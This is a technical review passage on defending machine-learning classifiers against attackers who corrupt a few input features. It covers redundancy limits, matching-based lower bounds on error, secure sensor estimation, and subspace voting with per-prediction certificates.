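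A sparse projection can still use every feature. If each of 100 sums uses 5% of the pixels, the sums together may cover the whole image, and the average pixel appears in only five of them. In ordinary PCA, a corrupted pixel can affect all 100. Sparse PCA might therefore also help against sparse attacks, if the next stage can tolerate a few very wrong sums. Subspace voting is similar in that each voter uses few features but the voters together use many. The warning from Mesterharm and colleagues applies to classifiers that drop redundant features altogether.

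### Converting one kind of robustness into the other

If feature values lie between 0 and 1, changing k features produces an L1 change of at most k and an L2 change of at most √k. A classifier that withstands every L1 change up to 12 therefore withstands any change to 12 features. An L2 guarantee would need a limit of √12, or about 3.5, to cover the same changes. The usual L2 limit of 0.5 doesn't cover changing even one feature from 0 to 1. An L-infinity guarantee would need a limit of 1, which allows the attacker to replace the entire input.

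The same limit covers fewer colour pixels than greyscale ones, because each colour pixel holds three numbers. An L1 limit of 12 covers only four colour pixels. Covering 20 would take an L1 limit of 60 or an L2 limit of √60, about 7.7.

Training against a norm-bounded attack can protect a model from sparse attacks slightly more than the conversion guarantees. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports tests on CIFAR-10, whose colour images have 1,024 pixels each, with an attacker who could change 20 pixels. Accuracy under attack was 0% for an undefended model, 5–7% for models trained against L-infinity attacks, 5–14% for L2 and about 17% for L1. The two best models trained against sparse attacks reached 36% and 62%. L1 training probably transfers better than L2 or L-infinity training because L1 attacks also concentrate their changes on relatively few pixels.

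All of these figures are upper estimates, and stronger attacks have since lowered most of them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested a partly different set of models against its new attack and the older ones together. Accuracy fell to 3–7% for models trained against L-infinity attacks, 4–11% for those trained against L2 attacks, and 32% and 56% for the two trained against sparse attacks.

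Robustness to changes in a few features does not guarantee robustness to small changes in all of them. Suppose 101 rules vote, each answering "yes" if its own feature is above 0.5, and every feature equals 0.51. If an attacker overwrites any 50 features, "yes" still wins by at least 51 votes to 50. But if the attacker lowers every feature by 0.02, all 101 rules vote "no".

Robustness under one norm doesn't reliably transfer to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower in the worst case across several norms than under L-infinity attacks alone.

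Some attackers can change only a few features, and each only slightly. A defence against changes to a few features, or against slight changes to all of them, is enough to stop these attackers, but they can still reduce the accuracy of an undefended model. In another test from *Sparse-PGD*, the attacker could change a patch of 208 pixels in a much larger image, each by at most 8/255, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 44%.

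### Building a defence against both

For some data, no classifier can withstand both kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a variant of the earlier Gaussian example. Each input has one strong feature that usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features with means of 0.01 or −0.01.

An L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature of a +1 input down by 0.02, so that the weak features look like those of a −1 input while the strong feature is still usually +1. Another attacker can take a −1 input and reverse only its strong feature. The resulting inputs have exactly the same distribution as those from the first attack, but the correct answer is −1 instead of +1. Any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%. Tramèr and Boneh describe the reversal as an L1 change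 of 2, but it alters only one feature, so their proof also covers a sparse attacker who can change only one feature.

The conflict depends on the size of the shift. If the attacker can shift the weak features by only 0.005, those features still correlate with the true label, and their sum alone predicts it correctly about 69% of the time.

The most direct defence is to train on both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh generate an example of each attack for every training input, then train either on all of them or only on the most harmful one. In their tests with L1, L2, L-infinity and rotation attacks, accuracy was usually 5 to 10 percentage points lower than with training against each attack separately. *S2O* (2026) reports record accuracy against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, but its L1 limit is again 12, so by the conversion above it guarantees nothing against arbitrary changes to more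 than four pixels.

Passing separate tests for the two attacks isn't enough if one attacker can do both at once. The wide classifier in the table withstands either arbitrary changes to any nine features or a shift of 0.06 in every feature alone. But the worst nine changes leave its score at 0.05, and lowering the other 91 features by 0.001 each then flips the answer.

Mesterharm and colleagues suggest a defence against this combined attacker but don't test it. Each voter uses a different group of features and is trained to withstand small changes to them, and the majority decides the label. Suppose there are two labels and 25 voters with no features in common, and at least 20 voters stay correct under any small change. Changing five features arbitrarily can make at most five of those 20 wrong, so the correct label still wins by at least 15 votes to 10. The defence works for up to seven arbitrary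 changes, where the vote is 13 to 12 in the worst case.

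## Choosing the budget and finding the limit of any defence

The 25 voters in the last example withstand seven arbitrary changes, but whether seven is enough depends on the attacker. A defender has to estimate k from what an attacker could reach, then find out whether the data are redundant enough for any classifier to withstand that many corruptions. If they aren't, the defender needs more sources of information or better protection for the existing ones, because a better classifier won't help.

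### Counting what an attacker can reach

The number of columns is a poor guide to the budget, because one compromise often changes several of them. A false income on a loan application also changes the debt-to-income ratio and anything else the lender computes from it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, point out that an attacker may corrupt a sensor's readings by attacking the link that carries them. Ten sensors that share one radio link therefore count as one target in the budget.

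The defender can list every separate entry point, such as a login, a cable or a paper form, and note which columns each one exposes. The budget is the number of entry points that one attacker could plausibly compromise for the same input.

Suppose a lender's 40 columns come from four sources: 12 from the applicant's form, 15 from a bank's account feed, 8 from a credit bureau and 5 from an employer. If the attacker can corrupt any one source, a defender who counts columns has to set k = 15. That budget also allows for an attacker who alters a few columns from every source, which the real attacker can't do. A perfect defence would then require applicants with different labels to differ in at least 31 of the 40 columns, by the condition proved below. A defender who counts sources sets k = 1 and needs those applicants to differ in only three of the four sources.

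Some sources are harder to corrupt than others. The defender can allow for this by adapting the cap that Dekel and colleagues put on the total importance of the corrupted features, so that it limits the total effort needed to corrupt them instead. If the form takes 1 unit of effort to forge, the employer's records 3, the bank feed 4 and the credit bureau's file 6, an attacker with 5 units can corrupt both the form and the bank feed but cannot corrupt the credit file. A field that applicants fill in themselves and nobody checks takes no effort to falsify, so the defender should leave it out or assume that it is always false.

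Any such estimate will be rough, so it is worth working out the limit for several budgets.

### Why 2k matters

Suppose two inputs, x and x′, have different labels and differ in at most 2k features. Those features can be split into two groups of at most k each. Let z have the values of x′ in the first group and the values of x everywhere else. Then z differs from x only in the first group and from x′ only in the second, so an attacker who can change up to k features can turn either input into z. Any label a classifier gives z is therefore wrong for x or for x′.

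This holds for every classifier, however large or well trained. Checking that each feature lies in its normal range doesn't help either, because every value in z comes from a genuine input. The argument also works when some features use up more of the attacker's budget than others, as long as the budget is enough to corrupt each of the two groups on its own.

If inputs with different labels always differ in at least 2k + 1 features, a perfect defence exists in principle. The classifier looks for any legitimate input within k changes of the one it received and returns that input's label. Any two legitimate inputs within k changes of the received one differ in at most 2k features, so they must have the same label. This defence is difficult to build in practice because nobody has a list of all legitimate inputs.

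Suppose five sensors each report the label directly, as 0 or 1. The two possible inputs, 00000 and 11111, differ in five features. With k = 2, a majority vote always gives the right answer, because 2k is less than five. With k = 3, the attacker can produce 00011 by changing three sensors in 11111 or two in 00000, so the defender can't tell which input was the original. A sixth sensor wouldn't help, because three corruptions would produce a tie.

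The earlier rule that outputs "yes" only if all three features are true has no redundancy. The inputs 111 and 110 have different labels but differ in only one feature, so an adversary who can corrupt one feature can make any classifier fail on one of them.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, use rules of this kind to compare definitions of a successful attack. Nobody can fool a classifier that has learned the rule exactly if the altered input's label counts as correct, but one change can be enough if the original input's label does.

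Diochnos and colleagues prefer to judge a classifier against the altered input's own label, and prove a limit under that definition. If an input consists of d uniformly random bits and a classifier has an error of 1%, changing about 1.17√d of the bits is enough to raise its error to 50%. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 changes. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the √d growth to any independent features. But the features of real data are rarely independent, and Diochnos and colleagues say their results don't cover images or voices.

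### The lowest error any classifier can reach

In most data, some inputs with different labels are close together and others are far apart. *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) shows how to find the lowest possible error for such data when there are two labels. It treats this as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier to minimise the error and the attacker chooses corruptions to maximise it. Mansour's *Robust Probabilistic Inference* describes an earlier game in which the attacker selects a rule for modifying inputs. The attacker in the 2015 paper is stronger because it sees the input before deciding how to corrupt it.

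The game starts from a graph with the original inputs on one side and the corrupted inputs on the other. A line joins each original to every corrupted version the attacker could make from it. Feige and colleagues then derive a second graph, with the "yes" inputs on one side and the "no" inputs on the other. A line joins two inputs if the attacker could turn both into the same corrupted input. A sparse attacker who can set up to k features to any value can do this when the two inputs differ in at most 2k features.

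In this example, six equally common inputs each have six yes-or-no features. The table shows how many features differ between each "yes" input and each "no" input.

| | D = 110000 (no) | E = 001100 (no) | F = 111111 (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 000000 (yes) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B = 010111 (yes) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C = 101011 (yes) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With k = 1, lines join the pairs that differ in at most two features: A–D, A–E, B–F and C–F. The attacker chooses as many of these pairs as possible without using any input twice. Such a set is called a maximum matching, and one example is A–D and B–F. The attacker sends 100000 whenever the original is A or D, and 110111 whenever it is B or F. Any classifier gets exactly one input in each pair wrong, so the attacker can always force two errors in six. No larger matching exists, because every pair includes A or F.

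The defender wants a minimum vertex cover, which is the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one end of every line. Here that set is A and F. The defender gives up on those two and protects the other four, answering "yes" to anything within one change of B or C and "no" to anything within one change of D or E. No input is within one change of both groups, since B and C each differ from D and E in four features. The defender therefore makes at most two errors in six, the same number the attacker can force.

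Each of the six inputs conflicts with another, but the defender loses only two of them. When nobody attacks, the defender can label even those two correctly, because neither 000000 nor 111111 is within one change of a protected input. Clean accuracy is therefore 100%. With k = 2, every pair except A–F conflicts. The attacker can pair A with D, B with E and C with F, so no classifier does better than guessing.

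In every bipartite graph, the largest matching and the smallest cover have the same size, so the two players' best results are always equal. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) identifies this as the König–Egerváry theorem and extends it to continuous data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also computes the best attack by matching.

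If some inputs are more common than others, each counts in proportion to its frequency, and the attacker can divide an input's weight among several inputs that conflict with it. In the three-feature rule, suppose half of all inputs are 111 and the other half are spread evenly over the other seven combinations. With k = 1, 111 conflicts with every combination except 000. Those six combinations make up 6/14 of all inputs, so the lowest possible error is about 43%, which the defender achieves by answering "yes" when at least two features are true. Always answering "yes" would give an error of 50%, so the features are of little use once the attacker can change one.

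Answering at random can help the defender when there are three or more labels, but not when there are two. Suppose two sensors each report one of three equally common labels, and the attacker can corrupt one sensor. When the sensors disagree, one of them is right, so a coin toss between their two answers gives an error of 50%. A fixed rule can protect only one of the three labels from every attack, so its error is at least 67%. The coin toss helps only if the attacker can't predict it.

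In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) use linear programming to compute the limit for any number of labels. The calculation has to include every group of three or more inputs that can be corrupted into the same input, so it quickly becomes too large. For images in ten classes, they therefore included only groups of at most four inputs. At small budgets, using pairs alone gave almost the same answer.

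### Learning a defence from a sample

The defender in this game knows every possible input, its label and its frequency. Feige and colleagues also consider a defender who has only a clean labelled sample, a fixed set of candidate classifiers and a complete list of the corrupted versions the attacker could make of each input.

Their algorithm starts by giving every corrupted version of every training example equal weight. In each round, it picks the candidate with the lowest weighted error, then raises the weights of the versions that this candidate gets wrong. It then rescales the weights so that each original example counts the same as before. After many rounds, the defence is a mixture of the candidates picked, and it uses one at random for each prediction.

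Feige and colleagues prove that this mixture's error on the sample is within ε of the lowest that any mixture of the candidates can reach. The bound also holds for new inputs with probability 1 − δ if the sample has about (1/ε⁴) log(|H|/δ) examples, where |H| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is roughly 170,000 examples. If all the candidates are poor, the mixture can still have a high error, because the guarantee compares it only with other mixtures of the same candidates.

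The length of the list of corrupted versions is a bigger obstacle for sparse attacks. With 100 yes-or-no features and a budget of five, each input has about 79 million possible versions. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of that figure, but every round has to go through the whole list. If each feature has ten possible values, the list has more than four trillion entries. If features can take any real value, the list is infinite.

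*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) extends the result to infinite sets of classifiers and to more than two labels, and reduces the factor 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². But its sample size grows slightly faster than the number of versions per input, while Feige and colleagues' doesn't depend on that number. With 79 million versions per input, Feige and colleagues' bound requires far fewer examples if the set of classifiers is finite and not extremely large.

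### The same condition for sensors

Control engineers have a version of the 2k condition for estimating a system's state, meaning the numbers that describe it at a given moment, such as the angle and speed of each generator in a power network. Fawzi and colleagues model each sensor's reading as a fixed weighted sum of these numbers. They prove that an estimator can recover the state despite k attacked sensors if and only if any two different states produce different readings on more than 2k sensors. The proof splits the differing sensors into two groups, as above. A classifier can work with less redundancy, because confusing two states does no harm if they have the same label.

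Readings collected over time can add redundancy. Suppose five sensors each measure a different quantity, and at every step each value moves to the next sensor in a cycle. At any moment, two states that differ in a single value differ on only one sensor, so the system can't tolerate any corruption. Over five steps, the difference reaches every sensor, so the system can tolerate two attacked sensors.

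This works only if the same sensors stay under attack. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when taking over a sensor takes longer than the estimation. An attacker who can switch sensors at each step needs to corrupt only one at a time, because they can follow the difference from sensor to sensor and hide it.

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost every system of this kind, observed for long enough, can tolerate attacks on any number of sensors below half. Their model of a power network has 35 sensors, so that limit would be 17, but the network is an exception. Its state cannot be recovered without the one sensor that measures a generator's angle, so it cannot tolerate even one attack. With that sensor protected, their simulations recovered the state in every trial with up to four attacked sensors, and in more than 90% with up to 12. The simulations chose the attacked sensors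 and the false values at random, so a deliberate attacker might do more harm.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states that, without noise, a system withstands k attacked sensors exactly when its state can still be recovered after any 2k sensors are removed. Checking every possible set is slow, since 35 sensors have about 34 billion subsets, and Fawzi and colleagues think a much faster general method is very unlikely to exist.

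### Checking redundancy on real data

Bhagoji and colleagues turned the matching result into a check that a defender can run on labelled data. They took 2,000 images from each of two classes and measured the distance between every pair from different classes. They then joined the pairs no further apart than twice the budget and computed the largest matching with a standard software routine. The number of matched pairs divided by the number of examples is the lowest error that any classifier can have on that sample under attack. For sparse attacks, the distance is the number of features, or sources, in which two examples differ.

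Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) build the same graph in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* and also use it as a defence. They remove the smallest cover from the training data, which leaves examples of different classes well separated, and train a nearest-neighbour or tree-based classifier on the rest. With three or more labels, finding the smallest cover is computationally hard, but a simple greedy method finds one at most twice as large.

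A high figure from the matching check is a serious warning. The limit computed from a sample is, on average, no higher than the true limit, because the calculation can fit a classifier to those particular examples. A low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the sample may be too small to contain the conflicting pairs, especially if each example is rare.

Numerical features make the problem worse. Two people's incomes are rarely exactly equal, so almost every pair of examples differs in every numerical column and the check finds no conflicts. Rounding the values first lets the check find conflicts again. The result is then exact for a classifier that uses only the rounded values, but one that uses the full values might do better.

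In a second check, the defender deletes 2k features or sources, trains a new classifier on the rest and measures its error. With ten sources and k = 1, there are only 45 pairs to try. For larger problems, the defender can remove the most useful features one at a time.

This works because, for any set of 2k features, no defence against k corruptions can have a lower error than the best possible classifier without those features. The attacker divides the set into two halves. In a "yes" input, it overwrites the first half with values from a random "no" input that has the same remaining features. In a "no" input, it overwrites the second half with values from a "yes" input chosen the same way. In both cases, the first half comes from a "no" input and the second half from a "yes" input, so only the remaining features give any information about the label. But a trained classifier may be worse than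 the best possible one, so a high error in this test suggests a limit without proving it.

Data can pass both checks and still be impossible to defend. In the earlier Gaussian example, an attacker can hide the label by changing about 80 of the 10,000 features. Any two examples differ in all 10,000 features, so the matching check finds no conflict for any budget below 5,000. Deleting 160 features raises the error only from 15.9% to 16.1%, because the attack depends on choosing different features for each input.

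A good defence may exist without anyone knowing how to build it. Dai and colleagues used training images to compute the lowest possible error under L2 attacks, and compared it with the error of the best certified image classifiers they could find. For handwritten digits, the classifiers' error was 27% at an L2 limit of 1.52 and 44% at a limit of 2. For small colour photographs, it was 60% at a limit of 1 and 80% at a limit of 2. The lowest possible error was zero in all four cases. Dai and colleagues suggest that the type of classifier or the training method might explain such gaps, but conflicts that the training images don't contain could also account for some of the difference.

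## Voting over small groups of features

Subspace voting trains several classifiers, called voters, on different groups of features and outputs the label with the most votes. An attacker who changes a few features can affect only the voters that use them. Ho introduced the random subspace method in 1998 to build forests of decision trees, and later researchers tested it against attackers only by experiment. Mesterharm and colleagues gave it a worst-case guarantee by keeping the groups so small that most voters use no corrupted features. Their version is a good baseline for other defences because it works with any type of classifier.

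### How a vote absorbs corruption

Suppose 15 voters choose between two labels and the correct one wins by 13 votes to 2, a vote margin of 11. A voter is corrupted if it uses at least one corrupted feature. In the worst case, every corrupted voter switches from the correct label to the other, and each switch lowers the margin by 2. Five corrupted voters leave the correct label ahead by 8 to 7, but a sixth makes it lose by 7 to 8. In general, the correct label still wins if M − 2c > 0, where M is the original margin and c is the number of corrupted voters. The same rule works for three or more labels, because the attacker's best strategy is to move votes from the winner to the runner-up.

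It is realistic to assume that one bad feature changes a linear voter's answer. The votes also have to count equally, because if the defender learns a weight for each voter, as some related methods do, the attacker may corrupt the voter with the largest weight.

When the task is to predict a number, the median of the voters' outputs can replace the vote. An attacker who corrupts fewer than half of the voters cannot push the median outside the range of the uncorrupted voters' outputs.

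### Four ways to form the groups

The simplest scheme splits the d features into T disjoint groups of about m = d/T features each, with one voter per group. Each feature belongs to only one voter, so k corrupted features corrupt at most k voters. With ten voters of ten features each, a majority of voters remains uncorrupted up to k = 4, but at k = 5 the attacker can force a tie.

Another scheme trains one voter on every possible group of m features. A voter escapes corruption only if all m of its features come from the d − k that the attacker left alone. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the share of voters that the attacker corrupts is

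1 − C(d − k, m) / C(d, m).

With d = 100 and m = 10, the share of corrupted voters is 47.8% at k = 6 and 53.3% at k = 7, so an uncorrupted majority remains through k = 6. No other grouping with ten features per voter can guarantee a majority at k = 7. Under any grouping, a randomly chosen set of seven features corrupts 53.3% of the voters on average, so at least one set must corrupt at least that many. But there are 17 trillion groups of ten features, far too many to train a voter on each.

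Mesterharm and colleagues therefore draw groups at random, typically 500 of them. If the attacker's features would corrupt 40% of all possible voters, the chance that they corrupt more than half of 500 random ones is below one in 100,000. This holds only if the attacker picks the features without knowing which groups the defender drew. In *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021) point out that random groups can overlap so much that, in the worst case, every voter uses the same feature.

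Such an extreme draw is very unlikely, but an ordinary draw also helps an attacker who knows the groups. With 500 random groups of ten from 100 features, a typical set of five features corrupts about 42% of the voters. But there are 75 million sets of five, and a binomial estimate suggests that several thousand of them corrupt at least half the voters, while the attacker needs to find only one. Against this attacker, 500 random voters tolerate four corrupted features, the same as ten disjoint voters. The defender would need about 25,000 random voters to tolerate six.

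Drawing new groups for each prediction, after the attacker has fixed the input, removes this advantage. This is practical if one model can make predictions from any subset of the features, as in the version of the method that *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) describes. Mesterharm and colleagues suggest a variant that needs less computation, which runs trained voters in random order and stops once the outcome is clear enough. Most votes are lopsided, so a few voters usually suffice, and the random order makes the classifier's behaviour harder for an attacker to predict.

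The last scheme creates voters by shifting a fixed pattern of features. With 12 features and three per voter, the first voter might get features 1, 2 and 5, the next 2, 3 and 6, and so on, wrapping round at the end, until there are 12 voters and each feature belongs to exactly three of them. In general, with d features and m per voter, each feature belongs to a fraction m/d of the voters, so corrupting k features affects at most a fraction km/d of the voters, whatever the attacker knows. The pattern 1, 5, 9 repeats after four shifts and gives four disjoint groups, so the disjoint split is a special case. The same limit holds if the defender pools the voters from several patterns. Mesterharm and colleagues reported no experiments with this scheme.

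| Grouping, with d = 100 and m = 10 | Voters | Share corrupted by k features | Largest k that leaves an uncorrupted majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint split | 10 | At most k/10 | 4 |
| All subsets | 17 trillion | 1 − C(100 − k, 10) / C(100, 10) | 6 |
| Random subsets | 500 | Same as all subsets, on average | Usually 6, but 4 if the attacker knows the groups |
| Shifted pattern | Up to 100 | At most k/10 | At least 4 |

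### Why tolerance depends on d/m

Under every scheme, the average feature is used by a fraction m/d of the voters. With a disjoint split, k must be less than d/(2m) to keep the corrupted voters below one half. When every subset of m features gets a vote, Mesterharm and colleagues approximate the limit as k ≈ 0.69 × (d/m − 1/2), which is 6.6 in the example. To tolerate twice as many corrupted features, the defender has to roughly halve the number of features each voter uses, which usually makes the voters less accurate.

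The advantage of using all subsets also shrinks when voters make mistakes even without corruption. If the vote can tolerate corruption of at most 20% of the voters, both schemes in the example withstand two corrupted features, which affect 20% of disjoint voters and 19% of all possible voters.

### Bounding the error with clean data

The defender can calculate a worst-case error without running an attack. For each clean test input, let M be the number of votes for the correct label minus the most votes for any other label. If k corrupted features can corrupt at most c voters, then

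error under attack ≤ share of clean test inputs with M ≤ 2c.

Mesterharm and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that decides whether a printed Arial character is italic. It has 25 voters, and each feature belongs to only one of them, so c = k. On 5,248 clean test inputs, the vote is wrong about 6% of the time. With five corrupted features, an input is safe if its margin is above 10, which means that at least 18 of the 25 voters are right. About 90% of the inputs are safe, so the error is at most about 10%, whatever values the attacker gives the corrupted features. The vote classifies about another 4% of the inputs correctly on clean data, but by too small a margin to be safe.

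The voters' mistakes don't have to be independent, because the calculation uses the actual votes on each input. The result still has sampling error, here about one percentage point either way at 99% confidence. It also assumes that the original inputs resemble the test data. The same margins can give certificates for single predictions, as the next section explains.

If k, the number of corrupted features, varies between inputs, Mesterharm and colleagues suggest averaging the bound over its distribution. Suppose five features are corrupted in 10% of inputs and none in the rest. The bound for the font classifier is then 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 10% = 6.4%. Averaging is reasonable when faults occur at random. But an attacker who can choose which 10% of inputs to corrupt would include the 4% with narrow margins, and the error could still reach 10%.

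### Results on eight datasets

Mesterharm and colleagues compared a disjoint split and 500 random subsets with an ordinary random forest, which is also a vote among decision trees. An ordinary forest has much less protection because each tree considers a new random selection of features at every branch, so a large tree probably uses most of the features. In the other two methods, each voter was itself a random forest trained on its own group of features. For the disjoint split, the researchers report the best result from nine values of T between 3 and 31. The random subsets had about as many features per voter as that best split.

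The attacker was deliberately weak and never consulted the classifier. For each input, it picked features at random, favouring those most informative about the label, and replaced each value with the most extreme training value on the other side of the feature's average. If a feature ranged from −2 to 3 with an average of 1, a value of −1 became 3. A still weaker version, which used random values from each feature's range, had done little damage even to ordinary classifiers.

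| Dataset | Features | Labels | Result as corruption increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions of an Arduino board | 1,024 | 11 | The ordinary forest got nearly half wrong, and random subsets did best |
| Emissions of a Raspberry Pi | 1,024 | 3 | The ordinary forest started slightly ahead but declined quickly after k = 10 |
| Emissions of a smart meter | 512 | 4 | Both voting methods largely resisted, and the ordinary forest did much worse |
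| Italic Arial characters | 409 | 2 | Both voting methods were well ahead at k = 35 |
| Botnet attacks | 115 | 2 | Voting tolerated about twice as many corrupted features, then declined rapidly after k = 20 |
| Indoor location from Wi-Fi signals | 520 | 5 | The attack barely affected any method |
| Marital status in census data | 68 | 5 | Voting lost some clean accuracy but led once corruption began |
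| Forest cover type | 54 | 7 | Voting helped only at k = 1 and k = 2 |

Voting helped most on the device emissions, where the same information recurs at many frequencies. The census data had much less redundancy. Clean error rose so quickly with the number of voters that the best split had only three. Three voters can tolerate at most one corrupted feature, and only if all three were right before the corruption. On the forest data, once k exceeded 2, every method did worse than always predicting the most common label, which no attacker can affect. The result for indoor location may reflect the attacker's method more than the classifiers' strength, since most of the Wi-Fi features are empty for any one input.

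The measured error curves are much better than the worst-case bounds, so a defender should not read them as robust accuracy. The Arduino data allowed about 13 disjoint groups of features (d/m ≈ 13). Thirteen disjoint voters can guarantee a correct answer against at most six corrupted features, and only if all 13 would otherwise be right. Even 31 voters, the most tested in the study, can guarantee nothing beyond k = 15 corrupted features. The experiments continued to k = 35, and voting often still did well there. Those results show that the weak attacker failed to change the votes of many voters whose features it corrupted, but a stronger attacker might change most of them.

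The plotted bounds for random subsets are averages over possible draws of the 500 groups, so they do not cover an attacker who knows which groups the defender drew.

### A test against every possible attack

For small budgets, the worst case can be measured exactly. A decision tree only checks whether a feature is above or below certain thresholds, so all values between two neighbouring thresholds have the same effect. Calzavara and colleagues therefore tried every set of up to k features with one value from each interval. Their defence repeats the disjoint split many times with new random groups and pools all the trees, up to 300. Corrupting k features affects at most k trees in each split, so the pooled vote has the same guarantee as a single split, and it makes fewer mistakes even without corruption. On breast tumour data, using 15 seven-group splits instead of one raised accuracy at k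 = 3 from 67.5% to 77.2%.

The table gives accuracy under the strongest attack for the best settings of each method.

| Data and budget | Ordinary random forest | Random subsets | Repeated disjoint splits | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, k = 3 | 0% | 44% | 61% | 73% |
| Breast tumours, k = 3 | 61% | 66% | 82% | 63% |
| Spam, k = 2 | 45% | 74% | 78% | 61% |

Repeated splits had the best accuracy of the three ensembles in each row, but on the wine data a classifier that ignored its input would have beaten all of them. The test sets for wine and tumours were also small, with 36 and 114 inputs, so repeated splits led random subsets on the tumour data by 18 inputs.

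Disjointness may not explain all of that lead, because the disjoint voters also used fewer features each. They used about 9% of the features for wine and tumours and 11% for spam, while the random voters used 20%. Corrupting three features affects about 49% of voters that each use a random fifth of the features, but at most 27% of the voters in an 11-way split. The researchers also tried random groups with 10% of the features, but 20% worked best on their validation data, which they held back from training to choose settings.

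### Choosing the number of voters

A defence against k corrupted features needs at least 2k + 1 disjoint voters, but this minimum leaves no room for mistakes. With k = 3 and seven voters, all seven have to be right on the original input. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, that happens on only 70% of inputs. With 11 voters, nine correct votes are enough. Even if smaller groups reduce each voter's accuracy to 92%, at least nine are right on about 95% of inputs. Real voters often make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Still, Calzavara and colleagues always found that the best number of groups was above the minimum.

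Neither T nor m has a best value that applies to all data. The defender can choose them with the clean-data bound as follows:

1. Set k, then keep together any features that one compromise would corrupt.
2. Divide the labelled data into training, validation and test sets.
3. For several values of T from 2k + 1 upwards, split the features into T groups of about m = d/T and train the voters. Repeat each split with different random groups and pool the voters if the cost allows.
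4. On the clean validation data, calculate the ordinary error and the worst-case bound at k for each T.
5. Discard any setting whose clean error is too high for the application, and choose the one with the lowest bound among the rest.
6. Compare that bound with the error from always giving the most common label. If the bound is no lower, the vote has no guaranteed benefit at this budget.
7. Calculate the bound once more on the test data and report that figure. The validation figure will tend to be too low, because the defender picked the best of several.

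When groups overlap, T and m vary separately, and the defender also has to find c, the largest number of voters that k features can corrupt. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that overlap makes exact guarantees computationally hard in general. The defender can easily get a safe overestimate of c by counting the voters that use each feature and adding the k largest counts.

Voting over small groups of features can greatly reduce clean accuracy. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on small colour photographs, using disjoint groups of pixels. One setting guaranteed correct answers for at least half of the images when up to 10 pixels were corrupted, and its clean accuracy was 75.0%. Raising the limit to 13 pixels lowered clean accuracy to 62.4%.

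Which features are grouped together matters, as well as how many. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend giving every voter a similar amount of useful information, because each wrong vote cancels a correct one. Neighbouring pixels contain largely the same information, so each voter's pixels are better spread across the whole picture. Compared with random groups, giving every T-th pixel to the same voter raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on colour photographs and up to 11.9 on handwritten digits. On tables, where column order means little, planned groups had no consistent advantage over random ones.

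### When voting fails

The guarantee assumes that corrupting one feature leaves all the others intact, but derived features break this assumption. If a lender gives income to one voter and the debt-to-income ratio to another, a false income corrupts both inputs. Mesterharm and colleagues recommend putting features that depend on one another in the same group, and they avoided datasets in which some features were clearly calculated from others. Preprocessing can also spread corruption. For example, dividing every value by its row total lets one false value change all the voters' inputs.

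The frequency bands in the emissions data all came from a single antenna, so somebody who took over the receiver could rewrite all 1,024.

Grouping by source avoids the problem but may leave few voters. The lender described earlier, with four sources and k = 1, would have one voter per source. All four would have to be right before the attack, because flipping one correct voter turns a 3 to 1 vote into a tie. The voter that uses only the employer's five columns may not be accurate enough. With a fifth source, the vote could still be correct if one source were corrupted and the voter for another source were wrong.

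Voting also fails when the label depends on a combination of features that no voter receives in full. The earlier rule outputs "yes" only if three features are all true. For more than half of the voters to receive all three, each voter must be given about 79% of the features, because 0.79³ is roughly one half. With 1,000 features, that is more than 793 per voter. A single corrupted feature would then reach about 79% of the voters, so the vote would have no guaranteed tolerance. No other method can protect this rule either, because it has no redundancy.

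In other cases the data are redundant enough, but the grouping fails to use the redundancy. Suppose ten yes-or-no features form five pairs. In every pair the two values match if the label is "yes" and differ if it is "no", while each value on its own is random. Five voters that each use one complete pair are always right on uncorrupted data, and their majority vote stays correct when up to two features are corrupted. A voter that uses one feature from each of two pairs does no better than chance. If the defender splits the ten features into random groups of two, the chance of keeping all five pairs together is one in 945.

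A defender could detect this mistake before any attack by measuring the voters' accuracy on clean data. If accuracy falls sharply after a split, the defender can try groups based on knowledge of the subject, or larger groups, which tolerate less corruption. The same drop occurred with the census and forest data. Mesterharm and colleagues advise testing several algorithms on validation data, because subspace voting does not suit every problem.

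## Guarantees for single predictions

The error bound in the last section is an average over many inputs. A lender deciding on one application may instead want a certificate that a few forged fields could not have changed that answer. Two methods provide such certificates when the attacker can corrupt any features. Feature partition aggregation counts the votes of classifiers that have no features in common. Randomised ablation runs one classifier on many copies of the input, each with most of its features hidden.

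### Half the vote margin

In Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature partition aggregation, a corrupted feature can change only one vote, which lowers the vote margin by at most 2. The certificate is therefore half the margin, rounded down. If 18 of 25 votes are for "italic" and 7 are for "upright", the margin is 11 and the certificate is 5.

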